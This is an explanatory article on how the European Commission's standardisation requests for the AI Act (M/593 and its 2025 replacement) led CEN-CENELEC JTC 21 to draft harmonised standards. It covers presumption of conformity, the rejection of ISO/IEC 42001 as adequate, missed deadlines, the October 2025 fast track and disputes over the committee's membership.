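# The EU's standardisation request for the AI Act (M/593) and the harmonised standards of CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

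## How a European standard gains legal effect, and the request of May 2023

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk AI systems, which are those used in areas (such as hiring or critical infrastructure) or products that the Act lists as posing serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.

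The Act sets out what providers must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering) to write them. Both are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. The Commission made this request, numbered M/593, in May 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated, and replaced it in June 2025 with one that matched the final law.

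### The division of labour since 1985

According to *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ho-Dac, 2023), the harmonisation of national laws had grown too extensive by the mid-1980s. Under the "New Approach", which EU product law has followed since 1985, legislators set only "essential requirements" of safety, health or other public interests, and standards bodies supply the technical specifications. The New Legislative Framework of 2008 tightened the rules on testing products before sale and policing them afterwards. Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 now governs how the Commission requests standards and gives them legal effect. A standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law is called a harmonised standard.

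Ho-Dac calls the AI Act's references to fundamental rights unprecedented in this family of product laws, which had previously dealt with health and safety. Standards committees have long experience of describing the technical state of the art, but very little of analysing human rights.

For high-risk systems, the essential requirements stand in Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 adds a duty about the provider's own organisation.

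- Article 9: run a risk management system throughout the system's life.
- Article 10: govern the data used for training, validation and testing, and check it for quality and bias.
- Article 11: draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and keep it up to date.
- Article 12: build the system so that it logs events automatically.
- Article 13: make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret its output, and supply instructions.
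- Article 14: design the system so that people can oversee it effectively.
- Article 15: reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Article 17: operate a documented quality management system.

### From request to citation

A harmonised standard normally passes through seven steps.

1. The Commission consults the standards organisations, EU-funded stakeholder groups and a committee of member states, and then adopts a standardisation request as a formal decision.
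2. The organisations it addresses accept or refuse. If they refuse, the request cannot serve as a basis for the work.
3. A technical committee drafts the text. For AI this is JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, which experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers and have no vote.
4. The draft, now labelled prEN, goes to enquiry, a stage of public comment and voting. The committee then works through the comments.
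5. The national members hold a formal vote on the final text. If they approve it, it becomes a European standard, or EN. For the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional package of measures to speed up delivery.
6. The Commission assesses whether the standard fulfils the request and satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. An annex, known as Annex ZA, shows which clauses correspond to which provisions of the law.
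7. If the assessment is favourable, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the EU. This is citation. The Journal carries only the reference and not the text of the standard.

At the sixth step, the Commission can reject a standard but cannot rewrite it. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that it may not interfere in the technical substance of a standard once the procedural and legal conditions are met. It also said that its own staff would assess the AI standards, mainly staff from its AI Office, with help from its Joint Research Centre. In February 2025, about a dozen officials practised this assessment by reviewing all the drafts that existed at the time.

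Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection to a cited standard if it believes the standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission then decides whether to maintain the citation, maintain it with a restriction or withdraw it.

### What the presumption gives a provider

Article 40(1) of the Act, which RGPD's *Article 40* reproduces, gives a harmonised standard legal effect once its reference has been published in the Official Journal in accordance with Regulation 1025/2012. A high-risk AI system that conforms to such a standard, or to parts of it, "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15). A general-purpose AI model that conforms is presumed to meet the obligations in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V. Both presumptions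 hold only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

A provider that follows an adopted but uncited standard gains no presumption of conformity. A cited standard gives a presumption only for the requirements it covers, so following one on logging creates no presumption about human oversight. Public authorities can rebut the presumption, but according to the European Commission, the burden is on them to disprove conformity.

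Article 40(1) mentions only Section 2 of Chapter III, but Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3. Read literally, Article 40(1) therefore leaves unclear what a provider would gain from a cited standard on quality management, the subject of JTC 21's EN 18286. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a paragraph to Article 40(2) that refers to a presumption for Sections 2 and 3 together, but left Article 40(1) unchanged.

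Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider may meet the requirements by other means. Under Article 17, it must record in its quality management system how it will ensure compliance if it does not apply the relevant standards in full or if those standards do not cover all the requirements. Under Annex IV, a provider that has applied no harmonised standards must also describe in its technical documentation the solutions it adopted instead.

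For biometric systems, such as those for remote identification or emotion recognition, the absence of a standard also changes who checks the product. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the rule. A provider that has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where these are available, may choose between assessing its own system and bringing in a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated. It loses that choice in any of these cases:

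- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available;
- it has applied the harmonised standard only in part, or not at all;
- common specifications exist and it has not applied them;
- the Commission has cited the standard with a restriction, in which case the outside assessment concerns only the restricted part.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. Providers of the other high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, assess themselves whether or not a standard exists. Applying a standard strengthens their evidence of compliance but does not change the procedure. A third rule covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Where that law lets manufacturers who have applied harmonised standards skip outside assessment, they keep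 that option only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2.

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission may adopt itself as a fallback. The European Commission's *Article 41* sets two conditions, both of which must be met. First, the Commission must have requested a harmonised standard, and the request must have failed in one of four ways: no organisation accepted it, the standards missed the deadline, they do not sufficiently address fundamental rights, or they do not comply with the request. Second, no reference to a standard covering the requirements has appeared in the Official Journal, and none is expected within a reasonable period. The Commission therefore cannot adopt common specifications just because a standard is late, if its reference is expected within that period.

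Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as cited standards, and the Commission must repeal them once it cites a standard on the same requirements. They are more binding than standards, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

### Why the Commission asked early

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 that June. On 20 May 2022 the Commission circulated a first draft of the request. According to a notice CEN and CENELEC published on trade-union comments, the Commission moved quickly because it wanted harmonised standards in place when the Act began to apply, which it then expected in late 2024 or early 2025. Bitkom's *Standardisation Request AI*, a position paper from the German digital industry association, welcomed the early start for the same reason.

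Because the Commission made its request before the AI Act was in force, the resulting standards could not yet be harmonised with it. Frost's *Standardization request in support of safe & trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2022) reported that the Commission did not yet expect harmonised standards, only work that could contribute to them later. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), dated 5 December, stated that the Commission might amend the request once the Act was adopted, and that the harmonised standards would build on the work already done. The draft set a deadline of 31 January 2025.

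The December draft also dropped ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, as an addressee. The first draft had been addressed to all three recognised European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Bitkom warned that the change would have very negative consequences for much of European industry. The Commission gave no reason for it in either the draft or the final decision. ActuIA, a French news outlet on AI, discussed the change alongside the standardisation strategy of February 2022, which came with a proposal to amend Regulation 1025/2012. That proposal would reserve decisions on Commission requests to national standards bodies. Companies, including many from outside Europe, are direct members of ETSI.

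The wording of the December draft fits that explanation. In it, the Commission listed the EU's "digital sovereignty" among its aims and told CEN and CENELEC to report any "undue interference" with its policy objectives. The Commission had dropped both phrases by May 2023. It most likely left ETSI out to limit the influence of foreign companies, but this is an inference.

### The decision of 22 May 2023

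The Commission adopted the request as decision C(2023) 3215. The German text, *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), gives the deadline as 30 April 2025, three months later than in the draft, and the decision was to expire on 28 February 2026. CEN and CENELEC had a little over 23 months to produce standards on ten subjects. The annexes, *Anhänge des Durchführungsbeschlusses der Kommission über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), list the subjects and describe what each standard must contain.

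| Subject | Main demands | Article of the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk management | A continuous process that makers of regulated products can fold into their existing risk systems | 9 |
| 2. Data governance and quality | Procedures to find and correct bias, including discrimination through proxy data | 10 |
| 3. Record-keeping | Automatic logs that make the system traceable and help providers monitor it after sale | 12 |
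| 4. Transparency | Output that users can understand, and instructions covering capabilities, limits and upkeep | 13 |
| 5. Human oversight | Measures built in by the provider or carried out by the user; for remote biometric identification, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it alone | 14 |
| 6. Accuracy | Metrics and levels, specific to particular kinds of system where justified | 15 |
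| 7. Robustness | Treatment of errors, faults, inconsistencies and interaction with the surroundings | 15 |
| 8. Cybersecurity | Defences against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs crafted to mislead a model | 15 |
| 9. Quality management | A system for the provider's organisation, including monitoring after sale, that smaller firms can also apply | 17 |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Procedures for self-assessment and outside assessment, and criteria for assessors' competence | 43 |

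Technical documentation, the subject of Article 11, has no separate entry. All the standards had to reflect the "state of the art", which the Commission defined as consolidated good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. They also had to include objectively verifiable criteria and workable methods for checking compliance.

Civil society influenced how the request treated its sixth subject, accuracy. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request*, recalled that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had criticised the Act's reliance on accuracy because a cancer test can score well on statistical accuracy and still miss a dangerous share of cases. The Commission now defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, with the statistical measure as one metric among several. Shrishak thought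 this clarification was a step in the right direction but that the term was still misleading.

The Commission required standards that minimise risks to the fundamental rights in the EU Charter. CEN and CENELEC had to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection, ensure that the standards conformed to EU law in both fields, and report every six months on how they had done so. The December draft also required them to "ensure" the appropriate involvement of small firms and civil society, but the final decision required them only to facilitate it, which is the language of Regulation 1025/2012. The European Commission (2025) later acknowledged that fundamental rights might appear to be a new challenge for harmonised standards, and pointed to these clauses as measures already taken.

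The clauses did not specify a method. Ho-Dac objected that neither the draft nor the proposed Act explained how a technical standard should take account of a fundamental right. Shrishak had a similar doubt about the final decision. It gave the public interest a prominent role, but he could not see how the Commission would check that this interest was served when some participating companies had business models that might not serve it.

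ETSI kept an indirect role. CEN and CENELEC had to take its work into account, particularly on cybersecurity, testing and specifications for individual sectors, and agree suitable forms of cooperation with it. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request, as the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) records. A timeline in *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, by the Commission official André, dates the acceptance to June 2023 and the adoption of the work programme to September.

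## Whether ISO/IEC standards were adequate, and the replacement request of June 2025

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) already had a joint committee writing AI standards. Under existing cooperation agreements, CEN and CENELEC could adopt an ISO or IEC standard and offer it in response to a Commission request. This could save time, because ISO estimates that a new standard takes about three years from first proposal to publication, and the first request allowed less than two. Firms that sell on several continents would also rather follow one text than two.

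CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page on the work of JTC 21, lists identifying and adopting ISO/IEC standards among the committee's tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states a preference for international standards wherever they match the Act. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC had published 11 AI documents by June 2025, most of them taken from ISO/IEC. They included a vocabulary of AI terms and guidance on risk management. None of them gave providers a presumption of conformity, because the Commission had not yet cited any standards for the AI Act.

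### What the Joint Research Centre found

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, examined the available standards several times between 2021 and 2024 and expressed growing reservations about them as the law was finalised.

Nativi and De Nigris (2021), in *AI Standardisation Landscape*, compared the standards with the Commission's original proposal for the Act. They collected about 140 specifications, selected about 90 that dealt with AI risks across sectors, and studied 22 in full, 16 from ISO and IEC and six from ETSI. They divided the proposal's eight requirements into 24 sub-requirements and chose keywords for each requirement. Software searched the standards for these keywords, and experts then read the matching passages in context. A standard scored 1 on a sub-requirement if it contained relevant text and 0 if it did not. Its score on a requirement was the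 average over the sub-requirements, and its overall score was the average over the requirements on which it scored above 0.

The draft of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, scored highest, with 0.79 out of 1. It received full marks on quality management, and its zero on record-keeping did not count against it. Nativi and De Nigris concluded that the Act could build on existing work, and found three clear gaps. No standard dealt with data governance for AI systems that do not learn from data, with the duty to keep a single technical file, or with children's access to AI systems. The scores measured whether a standard covered a subject, but not how demanding its requirements were or whose interests they protected.

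Two further JRC studies appeared in 2023. *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023) examined specifications from IEEE, a professional association of engineers, and found that some of them filled gaps identified earlier. In May, five days before the Commission adopted its first request, the JRC published *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), which used expert judgement to compare the standards on JTC 21's preliminary work plan with the Act's requirements. The international standards covered those requirements only in part, but JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the gaps.

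By October 2024 the JRC could compare the international standards with the final law. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a policy brief that does not necessarily give the Commission's official position, raised several general objections. The standards tended to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, and they focused on the organisation more than the product. They did not cover many modern systems, such as those built on generative AI. The JRC also pointed out that a document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, because it sets no requirements for a system to meet.

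The brief went through the ten subjects of the request in turn.

| Subject | Existing work that could help | What the new standards still had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Safety standards under other EU product laws | A focus on harm to individuals, and tests showing that protective measures work |
| Data | None named | Data measures tied to the risks identified, and evidence for the choice of quality metrics |
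| Record-keeping | None named | A minimum set of information to log, and rules for drawing up a logging plan |
| Transparency | A planned ISO/IEC taxonomy, if it covered risks to people | Requirements for the content and clarity of the information |
| Human oversight | None named | Rules for choosing oversight measures and testing whether they are effective |
| Accuracy | Standards in progress for language and vision systems | General rules for justifying metrics and thresholds |
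| Robustness | ISO/IEC techniques for some types of system | Criteria for choosing measures, and defined test conditions |
| Cybersecurity | The ISO/IEC 27000 family, mainly for the underlying computer systems | A security plan covering attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned data |
| Quality management | Some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 | A focus on the product and coverage of everything in Article 17 |
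| Conformity assessment | ISO's general toolbox for assessors | Procedures adapted to high-risk AI |

JTC 21 then had 37 standardisation activities on its list. The JRC expected a small group of them, mostly European in origin, to set out the main requirements and refer to other standards for detail. On this view, the ISO/IEC texts were useful supporting material, but a provider could not rely on them alone.

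### Two meanings of risk

The objection about organisations' objectives rests on the definition of risk. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) compares the Act's wording with that of ISO 31073, ISO's risk management vocabulary.

| | AI Act | ISO 31073 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of risk | The "probability of an occurrence of harm" combined with "the severity of that harm" | The "effect of uncertainty on objectives" |
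| Can the effect be good? | No, because only harm counts | Yes, the effect may be positive, negative or both |
| What is at stake | People's health, safety and fundamental rights | The objectives of the organisation |

The two definitions can lead to very different conclusions, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications and marks people down for gaps in employment. Many of those people are women who stopped work to raise children. In a year, 20,000 people apply through the software, and 300 of them miss an interview they would otherwise have had. Few learn why. The company expects one complaint a year, costing €15,000, while retraining the software would cost €200,000.

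If the company's objective is profit, the bias is a small risk and the cheapest response is to leave it alone. Under the Act's definition, the company's expected loss does not affect the size of the risk. The harm is almost certain, and it is serious for the 300 people who lose a chance of work through discrimination. Article 9 therefore requires the provider to deal with the risk.

An ISO-style process would pick up the bias if the company made fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, but the company would decide whether to do so. The Act, by contrast, specifies the interests that every provider must protect.

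ISO uses both definitions. As *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) pointed out, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which helps committees write safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. ISO 31000, on risk management in organisations, defines it in relation to objectives. The Commission's original proposal for the Act did not define risk, but the final law uses almost the same wording as Guide 51. The conflict is therefore between ISO's traditions of product safety and organisational management, and it does not show that international standards in general are unsuitable for the Act.

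### The finding on ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation establishes, runs and improves its governance of AI, and outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. A certified provider might reasonably hope that it also met the quality management requirements in Article 17 of the Act.

The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 was adequate for the quality management system required by Article 17 and decided that it was not. It told the European Ombudsman that the standard and the Act use fundamentally different concepts of risk, and that their management systems have different overall objectives. An Article 17 system exists to ensure that the provider complies with the Act, whereas an organisation can run an ISO/IEC 42001 system well for other purposes, such as reassuring customers.

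This finding is compatible with the full marks the draft received in 2021. The earlier study assessed whether the draft covered subjects such as resources and accountability, which it did. The Commission later asked whether an organisation following the standard would meet the aims of Article 17.

The contrast can be exaggerated, though, because ISO/IEC 42001 also considers the people whom AI affects. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), it requires an impact assessment where a system could strongly affect individuals, groups or society. Such an assessment might well have uncovered the bias in the example above. But the standard governs an organisation's processes and does not determine whether a particular system may go on the market. Under the standard, what counts as an unacceptable risk depends on the organisation's circumstances, its contracts or the law.

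The defence of ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore that it can help meet the Act's requirements. The JRC thought that a European standard on quality management could refer to some of its technical and organisational clauses, provided that the focus stayed on the risks named in the Act. JTC 21 wrote its own standard, EN 18286, but Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the draft included notes for organisations already using ISO/IEC 42001 and an annex matching the structures of the two texts. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the international law firm CMS, concluded that most organisations could adapt their existing systems rather than rebuild them. However, a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 still gives no presumption of conformity.

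JTC 21 separated its work from ISO/IEC's on other subjects too. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (September 2024) reported that the committee had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC, because of the "specificities of the European context". A proposal for the risk management standard, published by BSI, the British national standards body, still called for comparing ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 with Article 9 and writing new requirements where those standards fell short.

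### The review of February 2025

Rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 did not guarantee that the European drafts would be better. The Commission had often relied on outside consultants to assess harmonised standards, and faults commonly emerged so late that it had to reject a text or send it back for revision. For the AI standards, it decided to have its own staff assess the drafts early.

The dozen or so officials who read all the drafts in February 2025 came from two units of the AI Office, the Commission's unit for digital standardisation policy and the JRC. They used the checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed for the outside consultants. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that its criteria include the following:

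- The requirements are coherent with EU legislation.
- The standard does not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably.
- The wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- The tests are reproducible, and their results can show objectively whether a product complies.
- The requirements concern the design and properties of the product, and not the competence or resources of the company behind it.

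The last criterion suits a standard on accuracy or logging better than one on quality management. Article 17 is about the provider's organisation, so a standard supporting it has to set requirements for the company. But the criterion helps explain why a management standard was a poor model for the other subjects.

The officials found three main faults, one of which was the level of detail in the technical requirements. The JRC had warned a few months earlier that a long list of abstract or open requirements would be highly counterproductive. For instance, an assessor cannot check a requirement to "use appropriate metrics" unless the standard also explains what makes a metric appropriate.

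Another problem was how the standards fitted together. The Act's requirements depend on one another. The risks that a provider identifies under Article 9, for example, should determine which data it checks under Article 10 and which events it logs under Article 12. If different groups of experts write those standards separately, a duty can be left out of all of them or appear in two with different wording. The remaining fault was in the structure and scope of individual drafts. The Commission did not tell the Ombudsman which drafts had which fault, but it considered the exercise useful to JTC 21's experts because it showed them the remaining gaps and what the Commission expected.

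### The decision of 23 June 2025

The Commission was already preparing a new request when the review took place. It had given notice of its *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* (2025) on 14 January, and it adopted the final text on 23 June as decision C(2025) 3871, also known as M/613.

The June 2025 request is legally a new decision, and its Article 4 repeals the old one, although the Commission called it an amended version of the first request in its reply to the Ombudsman. The Commission explained that the changes were extensive enough to make a replacement clearer. It said it made them because the request had to match the final text of the Act and because, in September 2024, CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays. The new request covers the same ten subjects.

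The decision covers standards only for high-risk AI systems. It does not cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, although Article 40 would allow a cited standard to give a presumption of conformity for those as well. In practice the two are not fully separate, because a provider may build a high-risk system on a general-purpose model. The JRC had argued in 2024 that the standards must work for such systems too.

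CEN and CENELEC may base all or part of a harmonised standard on an ISO or IEC text, but only if they can ensure that it is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. This includes consistency with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations, and with the values of the Union. The decision's recitals state this condition, and Annex II turns it into drafting rules. A standard may not contradict a definition in the Act. If a standard's definition differs from the Act's without contradicting it, its foreword and Annex ZA must point out the difference, and the Act's definition prevails. Drafters who borrow a clause from ISO/IEC 42001 therefore have to check whether "risk" means the same there as in the Act.

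The decision still requires objectively verifiable criteria and workable methods of assessment, where applicable. This requirement is hard to meet in standards that apply across all sectors, since no single accuracy threshold suits both a hiring tool and a medical scanner. Annex II accepts that a standard cannot always consider every intended purpose. The standard must at least offer a range of technical options from which a provider can choose for its own system, if possible with guidance on how to choose.

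Under the rules on references between standards, drafters may not claim that a clause covers a legal requirement if the clause only points to another standard that deals with it. They must also avoid chains in which one standard refers to a second and the second to a third. If a standard covers a requirement only in part, its Annex ZA must list what is missing. These rules address the kinds of problem the officials had found in February, though the Commission did not present them as a response to the review.

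Annex II then covers each of the ten subjects, mostly in a sentence or two. For all except accuracy and conformity assessment, it mainly requires the specifications to comprehensively cover every element of the corresponding provision of the Act. Because the Act was now final, the Commission could refer to its text instead of describing each duty again. It added specific instructions on a few points.

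- **Risk management:** drafters must use the Act's definition of risk.
- **Accuracy:** the standard must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure their metrics and levels, taking account of the risks to people.
- **Cybersecurity:** drafters must take account of the essential requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products.
- **Quality management:** this standard in particular must help to cover the technical documentation required by Article 11, which has no standard of its own.
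- **Conformity assessment:** the procedures must still serve both self-assessment and outside assessment.

Shortening the request left at least one inconsistency. Annex II announces specific requirements on human oversight for particular sectors, but its section on oversight contains none. The first request's two-person rule for biometric matches is now in Article 14 itself, so a standard covering every element of the article must still deal with it.

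The European Commission also tightened its supervision. CEN and CENELEC had to report every three months, instead of every six as in the first request, and give the Commission access to their overall project plan. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that the interval was six months, which does not match the decision. The Commission wanted public authorities to take part at every stage of drafting, so that they would raise objections before a standard was finished.

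The new deadline for both the standards and the final report was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the Commission adopted the decision. CEN and CENELEC had two months to submit an updated work programme, and the first of the three-monthly reports was not due until September. The decision expires on 28 February 2027, eighteen months after the deadline. These dates suggest that the Commission did not expect CEN and CENELEC to meet the deadline.

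## Missed deadlines, a faster procedure and the dispute over who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 30 April 2025 and then the one of 31 August. After reporting delays in September 2024, they had aimed to finish by the end of 2025, according to *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. By October 2025 they were aiming for the last quarter of 2026. At that time, the duties for many high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so providers would have had to comply before the standards existed.

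### Why the drafts were late

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with "the challenges being faced within JTC 21". It considered them mainly responsible for the work from accepting the request to delivering the standards. Its February 2025 review had also found faults in the drafts.

CEN and CENELEC said that JTC 21 had attracted the widest participation of any European work on AI standards. They presented this as a merit, but a committee that works by consensus needs longer when it has more interests to reconcile. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an industry group called the AIQI Consortium, described heated debates among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, he added that the delay had surprised few of those involved.

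CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that agreement was hardest on trustworthiness, datasets and bias. CMS also saw a tension in using standards to support legal duties that providers cannot avoid. Companies usually choose whether to follow a standard, and many standards exist to make products work together, as in video encoding. With mandatory duties at stake, participants had more to lose from an unfavourable clause.

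The Commission's timetable also contributed to the delay. Its first request allowed less time than ISO expects a new standard to take, and legislators were still changing the law during the first year of the work. The committee would probably have missed the deadline even if its members had agreed with each other.

The November 2025 edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gives a picture of the drafts more than two months after the second deadline:

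- **Quality management:** the working group had agreed its text unanimously on 14 October, and the enquiry was to run until 22 January 2026.
- **Cybersecurity:** the committee's leadership and the Commission had a draft to preview before its enquiry.
- **Risk management:** the experts were still working through requests to reconsider the clause on the risk management process.
- **Logging:** a three-month international ballot was due to open on 18 November, because ISO led this project.
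- **Data quality and bias:** the working group tentatively expected working drafts, an early stage, in December.
- **Transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness:** the committee had just approved new scopes for the two standards on these subjects.

### What companies said about the timetable

A late standard also shortens the time companies have to apply it. In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) examined this problem in March 2025, a month before the first deadline. They reviewed the state of the drafts and held in-depth interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI in different sectors, paying particular attention to how start-ups and other small firms were coping. The study came from the German AI Association, a trade body, and the General Catalyst Institute, founded by a venture capital firm.

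*Making digital regulation work*, a study summary on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that a company would realistically need six to twelve months to implement a single standard. According to the study, most standards were expected at the end of 2025 or in early 2026, which would have left providers seven months at most, and probably less, before August 2026. The study describes this timetable as unrealistic for most organisations, especially smaller ones.

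The estimate is useful as a warning, but no final standard existed in March 2025, so the companies could only predict how long the work would take. The 23 leading firms are also not a representative sample of providers, and firms facing new duties have a reason to ask for more time. The two best-known participants are unusual too. Mistral mainly supplies general-purpose models, which the standardisation request does not cover, and Helsing makes defence systems, which the Act exempts if they are used exclusively for military purposes.

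Bitkom, the German digital industry association, made a similar case in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*. It asked the Commission to postpone the high-risk requirements by 24 months and to draw on existing industry practice wherever possible.

### The fast track of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC first tried to free up their experts. On 30 September 2025 their technical boards, which oversee the standards programme, stopped registering new AI projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request. According to ETUC, the boards accepted that some of these projects met a market need. The projects still had to wait until the responsible working group had dealt with the enquiry comments on its requested standards.

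Between 14 and 16 October the boards went further and changed the procedure:

1. JTC 21 sets up a small drafting group of experts who are already active in the committee.
2. The group finishes six of the most delayed drafts. CMS reported that these concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects on which the experts most disagreed.
3. The working groups receive each draft "for information and final comments".
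4. The draft goes to public enquiry, where the national members vote and anyone may comment.
5. If the vote is positive, CEN and CENELEC can publish the standard without a formal vote.
6. JTC 21 starts on the next version immediately after publication and deals with the enquiry comments there.

Without the usual revision and second vote, a reader could point out a mistake during the enquiry and still see it in the published standard.

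CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. They argued that they had a duty to balance timely delivery with inclusiveness, transparency and consensus. The drafting group would only consolidate the texts, and the enquiry would stay open to everyone. They had also consulted the organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers in European standardisation.

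CMS reported that several members of JTC 21 disagreed, warning that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken the "core principle of consensus" and could have serious unintended consequences. In response, the chair of JTC 21 and the leaders of the working groups and projects drew up an implementation plan meant to take these concerns into account.

The critics had good reason to worry about the drafting group. It took over the wording of the most disputed texts from the working groups, which could then only comment. The national members still had real power because they could vote a draft down. But a member who found a draft mostly sound had to either reject it, causing further delay, or accept its faults until the next version. The time saved was also uncertain, because the Commission still had to assess each standard before citing it and might reject a text with known faults.

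### The postponement of the high-risk obligations

The fast track could not deliver the standards before August 2026, so the legislators postponed the date. The European Parliament and Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, nine days before the duties for the first group of systems would have applied. In the recitals, they blamed the late standards and member states' delays in setting up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements for making compliance more burdensome than expected.

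A timeline by the Parliament's research service, European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates.

| High-risk AI systems | Old date | New date | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

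The first group received less than the 24 months Bitkom had requested. If all the standards had appeared by the end of 2026, as CEN and CENELEC planned, providers in that group would have had eleven months to apply them. Eleven months is near the top of the range in the interview study, but that range was for applying one standard, and most providers will need several.

The Commission could also write common specifications itself under Article 41, but it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so. It said it valued standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society, and it wanted to keep supporting JTC 21. In the meantime, it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider common specifications if CEN and CENELEC delivered inadequate standards.

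This choice disadvantaged providers, because guidance, unlike common specifications, gives no presumption of conformity. But the Commission might have struggled to justify common specifications, because Article 41 allows them only if no citation of harmonised standards is expected within a reasonable period, and CEN and CENELEC were promising standards by the end of 2026.

### Who sits on JTC 21

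JTC 21 was criticised for its membership as well as its delay. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, argued that large technology companies dominated the committee and that the public could not check who was writing the rules. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had not done enough about either problem.

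The two sides largely agree on the facts about secrecy. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names or affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and their rules keep working documents inside the organisation. Their code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about one another. The Commission told the campaign group that the minutes could not be made public because of data protection and copyright.

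In May 2025 the group asked for the experts' affiliations under the EU's law on access to documents. It also asked for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission answered in August that it held no such documents.

CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public about this work, through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Anyone can also comment on a draft during the enquiry. But the enquiry comes at the end of drafting, and under the October measures the committee could leave the comments for the next version.

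Who dominates is harder to settle, because the two sides rely on different counts. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an article on the campaign group's report, gives some of the report's figures.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Survey cited by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Launched on 14 March 2025 |
| Method | A sample put together without an official list of members | A questionnaire from JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness |
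| Result | 23 people from academia (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%) | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half |
| Main weakness | It may have missed experts who are hard to identify | Experts who cared about the subject may have been likelier to answer |

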